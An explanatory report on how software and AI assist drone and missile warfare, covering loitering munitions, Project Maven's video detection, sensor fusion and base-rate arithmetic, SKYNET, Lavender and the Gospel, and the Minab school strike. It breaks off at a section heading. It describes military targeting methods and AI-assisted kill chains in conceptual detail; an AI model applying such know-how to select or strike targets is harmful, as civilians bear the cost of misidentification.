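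The operators of a Shahed choose the place it will hit, without knowing exactly what will be there on impact. The operators of a Harpy decide only that any radar of a certain type that transmits in a certain area during the next few hours is an acceptable target. Nobody chooses the specific radar or looks at what stands next to it. The Harpy therefore fits the US definition of an autonomous weapon system, and its manufacturer, IAI, calls it "fully autonomous".

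Whether this is enough human judgement depends partly on how reliably a signal identifies an enemy. FAS's *AGM-88*, on an American anti-radar missile, warns that friendly, neutral and enemy radars can look alike to such a weapon. The missile therefore relies on the launching aircraft's sensors and a human operator to avoid hitting its own side. It also has little time to search. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts its short flight with the Harpy's longer one, which allows the Harpy to look for radar sites that nobody has found yet.

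The Harpy's operators therefore have to be confident that no friendly or neutral radar with a similar signal will transmit in the area while the weapon is there. That may be a fair assumption over enemy territory in an open war, and few civilians operate air-defence radars. It would be much riskier near a neutral border or a busy coast.

The Harpy also shows that a weapon doesn't need advanced AI to select its own target. CNAS (2014), another think tank, called the Harpy's technology "not particularly sophisticated" and noted that states had been able to build such weapons for decades. It asked why they had not used simple autonomous weapons more.

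Definitions of "loitering munition" differ on who chooses the target. Brookings quotes a definition by the writer Paul Scharre in which the munitions search for targets and decide to attack them, and no human can intervene. In Hinz's definition, an operator is in control throughout.

### How large a share of drone use is this?

Anokhin counted 54,538 Shahed-type drones launched against Ukraine in 2025. About 32,000 of them (59%) were strike drones, and the rest were decoys meant mainly to distract and exhaust air defences. He recorded 7,263 hits, about 13% of all launches.

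Ukraine's General Staff counted 6,473 Russian strike drones in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Anokhin's figure for October 2025 was 3,063, so the number roughly doubled in a year if both counts exclude decoys. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's drone order for 2026 at more than 100,000, according to Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026).

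Ukraine overtook Russia in long-range drones in March 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down over 122,000 Ukrainian drones from January to November, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). That figure is unverified and doesn't separate long-range drones from other types.

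First-person-view drones are far more numerous. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council said the country's industry could make more than 8 million a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). Russia's order for long-range drones and the Ukrainian ones it claims to have shot down add up to about 220,000, which is less than 3% of the total for both kinds of drone. This is a rough estimate, because it compares orders and claimed losses with production capacity and leaves out Russia's own first-person-view drones. Long-range drones probably make up a few per cent of the armed drones in this war, and those that fly to the target without a pilot make up less, since some Gerans are now piloted.

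## What do computers do with the video and signals drones collect?

A Reaper transmits video for as long as it flies, unlike a basic one-way attack drone. In the US military and in Ukraine, software does the initial analysis of some drone video. It marks vehicles and people, follows them from frame to frame, puts them on a map and links them to other intelligence. People are responsible for checking the results, and some published figures understate their share of the work.

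### Too much video to watch

*The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), by the research organisation RAND, listed up to 192 people needed to keep one Predator or Reaper over an area day and night. They included 13 pilots and 13 sensor operators, counting both the distant crews and those near the runway. Another 84 handled the data, including 30 who analysed video and 23 who analysed intercepted signals. These figures covered every shift and allowed for leave and illness, though crews based together could share some staff.

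New cameras were expected to make the problem much worse. The Reaper's usual camera shows a narrow area, so each patrol produced one view to watch. Gorgon Stare, a wide-area camera system for the Reaper, covers several square kilometres at two frames a second and can supply ten or more separate views. RAND calculated that the number of views could rise from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. At 30 analysts per view, that would have taken about 120,000 people. Larry James, an Air Force general, gave a similar figure in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Focusing ISR*. He had roughly 6,000 analysts and expected to need over 100,000 by about 2015, an increase he said was not going to happen.

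RAND first proposed reorganising the analysts. After visiting the control room of a reality television show, where a small crew follows many cameras at once, its researchers recommended that the Air Force seat analysts in front of a shared display and assign them to an area instead of an aircraft. A companion study looked at new software.

In 2017, analysts still watched drone video by eye. Lieutenant General John Shanahan said they stared at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time, according to AIwire (2017). He also said they spent 80% of their time on mundane administrative tasks, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017). An analyst who spotted something typically typed it into a spreadsheet. Even a team working around the clock could analyse only a fraction of one drone's sensor data, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic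 Scientists.

In April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven, whose first task was to use artificial intelligence to sort video from surveillance drones (Breaking Defense, 2017). Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, said the software would initially look for 38 classes of object. He hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He also said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

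### From pixels to a point on a map

Because the aircraft moves and its camera swings, everything in the raw video appears to move. Software first stabilises the picture. It finds fixed features, such as road junctions, measures how far they have shifted since the previous frame, and shifts the new frame back by the same amount. Most of the remaining movement comes from vehicles, people or animals, although tall buildings can also seem to move as the viewing angle changes.

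The next step is detection, in which a neural network, a program that engineers train on labelled examples, searches each frame for objects. For each object it produces a box, a class such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score reflects how well the image fits the patterns the network learned, which isn't necessarily the probability that the object is a truck. If the new video looks different from the training pictures, the network might label a hundred objects as trucks with scores of about 0.9 when only sixty of them are.

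Somebody has to set the minimum confidence score at which the software shows a detection. Lowering it reveals more real objects but also produces more false alarms. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, so a network that wrongly marked something in one frame in 10,000 could give an analyst about 11 false alarms an hour from a single feed. Live analysis also takes a lot of computing power because each frame contains millions of pixels, as CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains.

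Tracking software links the boxes in successive frames. It predicts a car's next position from its last few and looks for a box nearby. This also removes some false alarms, since a shadow detected in only one frame doesn't form a track. But if the car passes under trees or beside a similar car, the software may lose it or start following the wrong car. During the eight hours that US forces followed the white Corolla in Kabul, a tracker could have switched to the wrong car at many points.

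The software places the object on a map by calculating where the camera's line of sight meets the ground, using the aircraft's position, the camera's direction and the height of the ground. A pointing error of a tenth of a degree moves the result about 17 metres sideways at a distance of 10 km. The Maven team used a Navy and Marine Corps tool called Minotaur for this step, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

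Finally, the software attaches other intelligence to the same point, such as an intercepted radio call or an earlier report about a building. Video may show that an object is a white car, but connecting the car to an armed group takes other sources. That connection can be wrong even when the software has detected, classified and tracked the car correctly.

### What the analyst sees and can correct

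For Project Maven's first demonstration, a startup charged $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Kraus (2026) reports this in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project. The current display, the Maven Smart System, puts a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video. Analysts review and validate the label, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. They can also switch between types of sensor on one map, whereas earlier analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places.

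An analyst who takes the time can correct a wrong label fairly easily, because the box draws attention to it. If the software misses an object, there is no box, and the analyst has to watch the video as before to find it. But the software saves time because analysts no longer watch all of the video.

Ukraine's live-streaming system, VEZHA, involves the same trade-off. Software ranks the incoming video by how much is happening, so fighting and large troop movements come first and nearly empty fields come last. Several operators can watch one feed together and log what they see, such as tank positions and artillery strikes. Their entries go onto a digital map with screenshots. Ranking is a sensible way to use a limited number of people, but if the software fails to detect camouflaged vehicles in a field, it will rank the field as empty and few people will look at it.

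### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion merges data from several sources into one estimate of what is where. A simple example is Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by sound. Each station can measure the direction a sound comes from, and the drone is where the lines from two stations cross. The result usually appears on the military's shared map within 12 seconds, according to CSIS.

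With two drones in the air, each station reports two directions. The four lines can cross at four points, but only two of those points have a drone. The software has to work out which directions belong to the same drone, perhaps by comparing engine noise or using a third station. Every fusion system must similarly decide whether two detections come from the same object before it can combine them.

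Suppose a drone's camera places a vehicle 100 metres east of a crossroads, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 20 metres. A second sensor places a vehicle 130 metres east, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. If both detected the same vehicle, the gap between their readings would have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 metres. The actual gap is 30 metres, so both readings could plausibly come from the same vehicle. If the gap were 100 metres, the software would normally record two vehicles.

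It also has to allow for the age of each reading. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres a second, so a five-second-old reading places it about 70 metres behind its present position.

If the software accepts the match, it can average the two positions, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. The usual method weights each reading by one divided by its variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

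- The camera's figure is 1/20² = 0.0025 and the second sensor's is 1/10² = 0.01.
- Dividing each by their sum, 0.0125, gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8.
- The combined position is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 130 = 124 metres east.
- The combined standard deviation is 1/√0.0125, or about 9 metres.

The combined estimate is more precise than either reading alone if the sensors' errors are independent and neither sensor is consistently off in one direction.

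Now suppose there were two vehicles. The camera saw a farm truck at 100 metres, and the second sensor located a military radio in a vehicle under trees at 130 metres. The calculation still gives 124 metres with a standard deviation of 9, because the deviation depends on the quality of the sensors, not on how far apart their readings are. But there is no vehicle at 124 metres, and the truck is 24 metres from that point, more than two and a half standard deviations.

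The identification is now wrong too, because the map shows one truck with a military radio. An analyst who points a camera at the area will see the farm truck and may take this as confirmation. People made a similar mistake in Kabul when they linked reports about ISIS-K to a car that probably had nothing to do with the group.

Fusion can also produce false precision by counting the same observation twice. For example, an analyst might watch a drone's video and write a report giving a vehicle's position. If the software treats the report and the video as independent readings, each with a standard deviation of 20 metres, it combines them into one estimate with a standard deviation of 14 metres, even though the report adds no new information about the vehicle.

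### How accurate are the results?

Maven's first results in the field were poor. In 2017, the team sent its algorithms to Somalia, where special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them, according to Kraus. With a contractor's help, the troops later found some uses for the software. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong.

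Trajectory Magazine gives a much better figure for the early trials: about 80% accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and types of building after a week. Both figures could be true, because "accuracy" can mean different things. If footage shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them plus 100 other things, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its marks are wrong. An analyst would need both numbers to know how far to rely on the software.

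In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data was weighted towards desert scenes, and its accuracy dropped in other surroundings. GZERO Media (2026) still lists this as a limit of the technology, noting that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

A network trained on desert images may fail to recognize a truck in snow, which changes the background and may cover part of the truck, or in smoke, which hides its outline. Some detail is also lost in the camera, before any software is involved. CSIS notes that fog, rain, snow and darkness can significantly reduce the effectiveness of ordinary optical and infrared sensors. More training images would help with an unfamiliar background but could not restore detail that the camera never recorded.

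In 2022, Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, trained software to follow Russian vehicles using footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces withdrew from the north, that footage became less useful and the team switched to drone video. The drone video showed vehicles from different angles and at different sizes and resolutions, so the old models were of little help.

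The Avengers now test models on pictures that they keep out of the training data, including tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Otherwise, a model could score well simply because it had been trained on the test pictures. In the team's experience, several small models, each made for footage from a particular type of drone, can be much more accurate than one large model.

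The amount of material such software can process is a stronger reason to use it than its accuracy. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, writes that algorithms can identify objects at a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. A model that is less accurate than a trained analyst can still be useful on video that no analyst would have watched.

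CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In an often-quoted result from those exercises, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. This result compares an exercise with a war, and it measures the output of a whole targeting cell rather than how often the software identified objects correctly. CSIS adds that the system has improved dramatically since then "by all accounts", but doesn't give an error rate.

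### Who uses these systems now?

"Maven" refers to both a Pentagon programme, which includes the detection algorithms, and the Maven Smart System, the software platform that displays their output. The data company Palantir built the platform, and in 2024 the version used by US forces in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources. Cukor said in 2026 that before such tools existed, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. These figures were illustrative, not measured, but they help explain why a shared display could matter as much as object detection.

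The platform has spread quickly. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). A Pentagon official said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). NATO's version became fully operational on 22 June (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, 2026). In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its units (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

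Most of those users may never look at drone video. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, reports that the system now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Marines use it to file situation reports, and Terrill writes that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. But *The Brain of the Battlefield*, DVIDS's account of a US Army exercise, describes analysts using the system to go through thousands of hours of surveillance footage.

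Analysis of drone video now also involves language models, the technology behind chatbots. A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that these models can take in thousands of detections from the video software and identify patterns over time. An analyst could ask in ordinary language whether vehicles keep returning to a building. The answer would depend on the earlier detections, including any wrong ones, and an analyst reading a written summary is further from the original video than one looking at a yellow box.

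In Ukraine, people still did most of the classifying and logging of live drone video at the end of 2024, although software had a growing role. Because automatic detection uses so much computing power, the VEZHA team reserved automatic analysis of recorded video for the hardest footage, such as high-altitude or low-resolution video. People can usually see what is in the clearer video from low-flying drones without help.

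Some of this processing is moving onto the aircraft. Ukraine had more than 500 Vector reconnaissance drones, which carry a computer that processes images in flight. Their manufacturer, Quantum Systems, was still developing software to let them recognise targets by themselves.

### Does AI replace 99% of human labour?

The summary of the CSIS paper on Ukraine states that AI replaces 99% of human labour in some functions. In the body of the paper, this figure applies to Griselda, a Ukrainian system that processes text and intercepted speech. A reader of the summary could easily think the figure includes video, because it comes at the end of a list that starts with drone footage analysis.

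Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, identifies their topics, and picks out names, places and other details. It then links these details across many conversations, so that two mentions of the same unit appear together. This work would otherwise need something like a large call centre. Griselda uses largely the same methods on the group chats in which Ukrainian soldiers report sightings of Russian equipment. Some of these chats receive thousands of messages a day.

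The figure comes from an interview with Oleksiy Teplukhin, the company's founder, who estimated that automating this work reduces the need for human labour by 99%. CSIS doesn't say how many people did the work before and after automation, or compare Griselda's mistakes with those of human transcribers. Teplukhin knows the system well, but he has an interest in making it sound good. His estimate is believable for transcription, where a computer can process many recordings at once. It is weaker evidence about interpreting what a conversation means.

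Even if it is right, the saving for a whole intelligence unit would be smaller. If transcription and extraction took 80% of the unit's time, cutting that time by 99% would reduce its total work by about 79%. The unit might also use the time saved to process far more conversations, and could then need as many people as before.

The Scarlet Dragon comparison of 20 people with more than 2,000 also works out to a reduction of about 99%, but the match is a coincidence. Cukor originally hoped that one analyst would do the video work of two or three, which would reduce the number of analysts needed by between a half and two thirds.

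Griselda also creates work for drone operators, who fly drones to the places it flags on the military's shared map to check whether the intelligence is right.

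## How does software find and propose targets?

Software can detect a truck in a drone's video, but the truck becomes a target only when a person or software proposes attacking it. This step, called target nomination, comes before anyone approves a strike, and software now does part of it for the US and Israeli armed forces. The public evidence comes largely from leaked slides, anonymous officials and official denials, and it rarely shows whether drones carried out the strikes that followed.

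### Recognising, inferring and ranking

Reports about "AI targeting" often run together three tasks that use different data and go wrong in different ways.

| Task | Data | What people set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a known type of object | Images, radar signals or sound | The types to look for, and how confident the software must be before it raises an alert |
| Inferring that a person or building is a target | Phone records, movements, links to known suspects | The examples of known targets, the behaviour that counts, and the score that puts someone on a list |
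| Ranking targets and matching weapons to them | A target list, and the position, fuel and weapons of available aircraft | The commander's priorities and any limit on expected harm to civilians |

A clear image of a tank is good evidence that it may be a target. The appearance of a family car or an apartment block isn't, so software that nominates one has to rely on indirect evidence about who uses it. Ranking software orders an existing list, so it can put a wrongly listed building at the top as easily as a correctly listed one.

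### Why most alerts can be wrong

How much people can trust an alert depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the software examines. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

- Of 10,000 vehicles in an area, 20 are real targets and 9,980 are not.
- A detector finds 95% of the real targets, which is 19.
- It wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles, which is about 200.
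- It therefore raises about 219 alerts, of which 19, or 9%, are right.

On a front line where half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the same detector would raise 4,750 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so 98% of its alerts would be right. An accuracy figure from a test is of little use to a commander unless the share of vehicles that are real targets is about the same in the test as in the area where the software will work.

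Before anyone attacks one of the 219 vehicles, further evidence has to separate the 19 real targets from the 200 false alerts. Suppose a second check passes 95% of the real targets and 2% of the false alerts. That leaves 18 real targets and 4 other vehicles, so 82% of the remaining alerts are right. For about 95% of them to be right, the second check could pass only one of the 200 false alerts.

This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. If the detector flagged farm trucks because their loads looked like rocket launchers, an analyst who watches the same video may make the same mistake. If half the false alerts got past the analyst, the final list would contain 18 targets and 100 farm trucks. An intercepted call, a view from another angle or several hours of watching what the truck does would help the analyst far more than another look at the same video.

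### SKYNET and Pakistani phone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, faced a far lower base rate when its SKYNET program searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) published a June 2012 NSA presentation about the program that Edward Snowden had leaked.

The NSA's analysts started with seven phones that they attributed to couriers. They described each phone by 80 features of its use and movement, such as how often it travelled. Then they looked for similar behaviour among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The method did not trace calls to or from known suspects, so a phone could score highly without having contacted one.

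To test the program, the analysts held back one courier's phone, trained the software on the others, and checked whether it could find that phone among randomly chosen Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to targets. They set the program to miss half of the couriers and measured how many of the random phones it flagged. Comparing each phone with the average courier gave false alarm rates of 20% or more. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut the rate to 0.18%. The rate fell to 0.008% after the analysts added phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

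A false-alarm rate of 0.18% among 55 million phones means about 99,000 false alarms, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* Even a rate of 0.008% means 4,400. If, as an illustration, Pakistan had 100 real couriers, the improved program would find 50 of them and flag about 4,400 other people, so roughly one alert in 90 would be right.

The test was also weak. It used seven known couriers, so missing one more phone raises the miss rate by 14 percentage points. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the software, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

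Of the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, who worked for Al Jazeera. A journalist who meets militants may well travel as their couriers do. The program detected this pattern of travel, but the pattern did not establish what he was doing there. The presenters were more encouraged by the finding that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance.

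Whether SKYNET led to any deaths is unknown. Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* repeats a claim by the news site Ars Technica and quotes a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, who said "we kill people based on metadata". SC Magazine doubted the claim, with reason. The slides describe a search for couriers and its preliminary results, but mention no strike. A courier can also be more useful to an intelligence agency alive, because he may lead it to someone more important.

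The US government does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. It used drones for its strikes in Pakistan in those years, so any strike that relied on SKYNET would probably have used one, but no public evidence connects SKYNET to a drone strike.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army has reportedly bombed targets proposed by software. One program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings, and another, Lavender, proposes people. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham (2024) wrote in *‘Lavender’* that the army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza with little human oversight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Abraham's investigation was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

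According to those officers, Lavender was meant to mark every suspected member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reported that the software listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war. People chose to include the lower ranks, who were probably harder for the software to identify because a junior member's calls and movements are likely to differ less from his neighbours' than a commander's do.

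An airstrike requires a location as well as a name. The Conversation describes a third system, Where's Daddy?, which monitored the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they returned home, often to their families. If Lavender marked the wrong man, Where's Daddy? could still give the army an accurate location for somebody it had no reason to attack.

The officers also said that the army let its personnel adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One said he would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). In the base-rate example, this check would remove women whom the software had marked by mistake, but hardly any of the men.

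Less detail is available about how the Gospel works. One former intelligence officer described it as "a mass assassination factory", and +972 reported that it generated targets "almost automatically". "Almost automatically" could mean that the software searched for buildings nobody had considered, or that it quickly assembled files on buildings already under suspicion. Searching for new buildings would transfer much more judgement to the software.

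The Israeli army rejected the account of Lavender. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, with analysts examining each target independently. It has been more open about the Gospel, which it describes as a tool that recommends targets for an analyst to check. But even a database nominates targets if it labels people as militants and officers treat the label as sufficient. The dispute over Lavender is mainly about whether officers did that.

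Similar accounts from six insiders are substantial evidence about practice in the units where they served, but weaker evidence about the whole army or the software's true error rate. The accounts concern air strikes in general and do not establish that drones carried out the strikes.

### From detection to nomination in US software

Even Project Maven's early object detection could contribute to an attack. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book about the project, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts a case from the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres from the raid, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press when helicopters struck them. He lost his right arm and both friends died. The US military rejected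 his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly identified a vehicle. Nothing in Shabibi's account suggests that the software had any information about who was inside, so people, who had little time, seem to have judged that the vehicle was a threat. The survivor said that helicopters, not a drone, carried out the attack.

Somalia is a better place to look for Maven's effect on drone warfare because US forces there relied on drone strikes and received the software in December 2017. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before that date and 153 in the two years after. Its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from about 0.39 to 0.52, and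 the rest of the rise in deaths came from the greater number of strikes.

These figures do not establish that the software caused the deaths. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the standard that strikes there had to meet. The troops there also disconnected the first algorithms, and the number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified. But the figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, and Shabibi found no other evidence for it.

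The current platform, the Maven Smart System, can go beyond detection to suggest possible targets and help personnel rank ways of attacking them, taking account of details such as fuel and munitions (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In a demonstration described in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), a Pentagon official showed the system weighing the available aircraft and weapons to turn an observed threat into options for a commander.

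In an invented example of matching weapons to targets, planners value destroying a rocket launcher at 10 points and a supply truck at 6. Drone A is close by and would destroy the launcher with a probability of 0.9 or the truck with a probability of 0.8. Drone B is farther away, so its probabilities are 0.7 for the launcher and only 0.2 for the truck, which will probably have left before the drone arrives. Each drone can attack one target.

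- Sending A to the launcher and B to the truck gives an expected value of 10 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.2 = 10.2.
- Sending A to the truck and B to the launcher gives 6 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.7 = 11.8.

The software would recommend sending A to the truck, even though A is also the better drone for the more valuable launcher. If the planners had valued the truck at 2 points, the totals would be 9.4 and 8.6, and the recommendation would reverse. Maven's method may be different, but any such program needs people to assign a value to each target. Civilians don't appear in this sum unless somebody adds a penalty or a limit for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, as saying that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm and therefore don't get them.

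### Targeting software in the war with Iran

The United States used AI on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, has confirmed this. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI helped to screen incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. He called the systems "tools, to assist human experts" and declined to name them (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). People familiar with the operations told Manson that the systems included the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's language model Claude installed on it.

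Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. O'Connor puts the total after a month at 13,000. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with a Pentagon review said Maven helped condense into minutes much of the work of drawing up proposed target lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts.

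Accounts differ on how many targets came from software. The Decoder writes that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Albergotti, though, was told that fixed military sites usually come from a list people have compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.

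These accounts can most plausibly be reconciled if the software often selected and ranked sites that people had already listed. Suggesting a naval base that has been in a database for ten years requires much less of the software than working out for the first time that a building is a military headquarters. Nobody has published how many targets were already listed and how many were newly identified. The software reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets and US forces hit about 1,000, but these totals don't show that they attacked whatever it suggested.

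The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". This could be true even if software proposed most of the targets, as long as a person approved each one. Approval doesn't show how closely anyone reviewed the proposals, which is hard to determine at this pace.

By July, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. If so, the campaign no longer needed faster processing. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

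Drones such as LUCAS carried out only some of these attacks. US forces also used crewed bombers and cruise missiles. Public accounts do not show whether any particular drone strike was aimed at a target that Maven had proposed or ranked.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Although this was not a drone strike, officials have described the role of US targeting software in it in more detail than in any other case.

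The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. The fullest account comes from officials involved in its investigation, who spoke anonymously in September, and much of the later coverage repeats what they told Bloomberg. They described several failures:

- The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls and separate entrances had divided it from the military area since about 2017.
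- An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to that database, as The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relates.
- Planners had little time to finalise targets, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had suffered staff cuts, reviewed the site.
- Some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, and expected Maven to flag intelligence that was outdated or inconsistent.

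Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

Senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, sources told CNN (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. It seems odd that some staff were waiting for software to warn them while their superiors were dismissing software warnings, but both could be true if the two groups were using different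 systems or working at different stages.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the public evidence does not establish that AI independently chose the school. As early as March, Albergotti's sources had blamed target lists compiled by people, not AI. The later account supports them that the error began with people, who had misclassified the site years before. But it also suggests that the software made the error more dangerous, because staff expected it to perform a check that its manufacturer says it was never meant to do.

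After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said the function had already found some anomalies. Its value will depend on whether it checks the target file against outside information. If it only searches the same database, it may find the same wrong classification. Outside information could have exposed the error in this case. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

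## What does the human decide at the trigger?

A person decides whether to fire a Reaper's missile, but usually can't check most of the facts behind that decision. The commander and crew rely on an account of what the target is, where it is, and which civilians are nearby. Other people supply much of that account, and software supplies a growing part.

### Who approves a Reaper strike?

Thompson, in *Cleared hot*, an Air Force article from the years when the Predator was still flying, distinguishes deliberate strikes from dynamic ones. In a deliberate strike, staff nominate and vet the target in advance, and an air operations centre checks the legal requirements, the weapon and the expected damage to the surroundings. In a dynamic strike, the target turns up during the mission. Most strikes by the wing in the article were dynamic, and they followed these steps:

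1. The crew find a possible target and tell a joint terminal attack controller, who directs air attacks for the troops on the ground.
2. The controller takes it to the ground force commander. A targeting specialist estimates the harm to civilians and nearby buildings, and a judge advocate (a military lawyer) checks that the strike would comply with the law of armed conflict.
3. If the commander is satisfied, he asks the first one-star general above him for approval.
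4. The controller sends the crew a standard attack briefing, and the pilot tells the sensor operator how they will carry out the attack.
5. The controller gives clearance and the pilot squeezes the trigger. The sensor operator keeps the laser on the target to guide the missile.

Deciding whether to strike took anything from a few minutes to several hours. The lawyer considers whether the strike would be lawful if the facts are as described, and the general decides whether to authorise it. The pilot judges whether the object on the screen is still the one in the briefing. The Reaper manual requires positive identification before firing, so a pilot who has clearance but can no longer identify the target should not fire.

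The crew may still be able to divert the missile after launch. It steers towards the laser spot, so the sensor operator could in principle move the spot to empty ground. If a missile averages 300 metres a second, a shot from 6 km away gives the crew 20 seconds. They would have to notice a problem, agree on it and find somewhere safe to aim before the missile was too close to turn, all over a satellite link with a delay.

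A first-person-view pilot may go through none of these steps. Somebody else may have found the target, but once the drone is close, the pilot can decide alone what to hit. The pilot may get a closer view than a general does, but at 100 km/h the drone covers about 28 metres a second. A pilot who first makes out a figure from 200 metres away has about seven seconds to judge whether the person is a soldier, whether they are trying to surrender, and whether to turn the drone away.

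### What the decision-maker takes on trust

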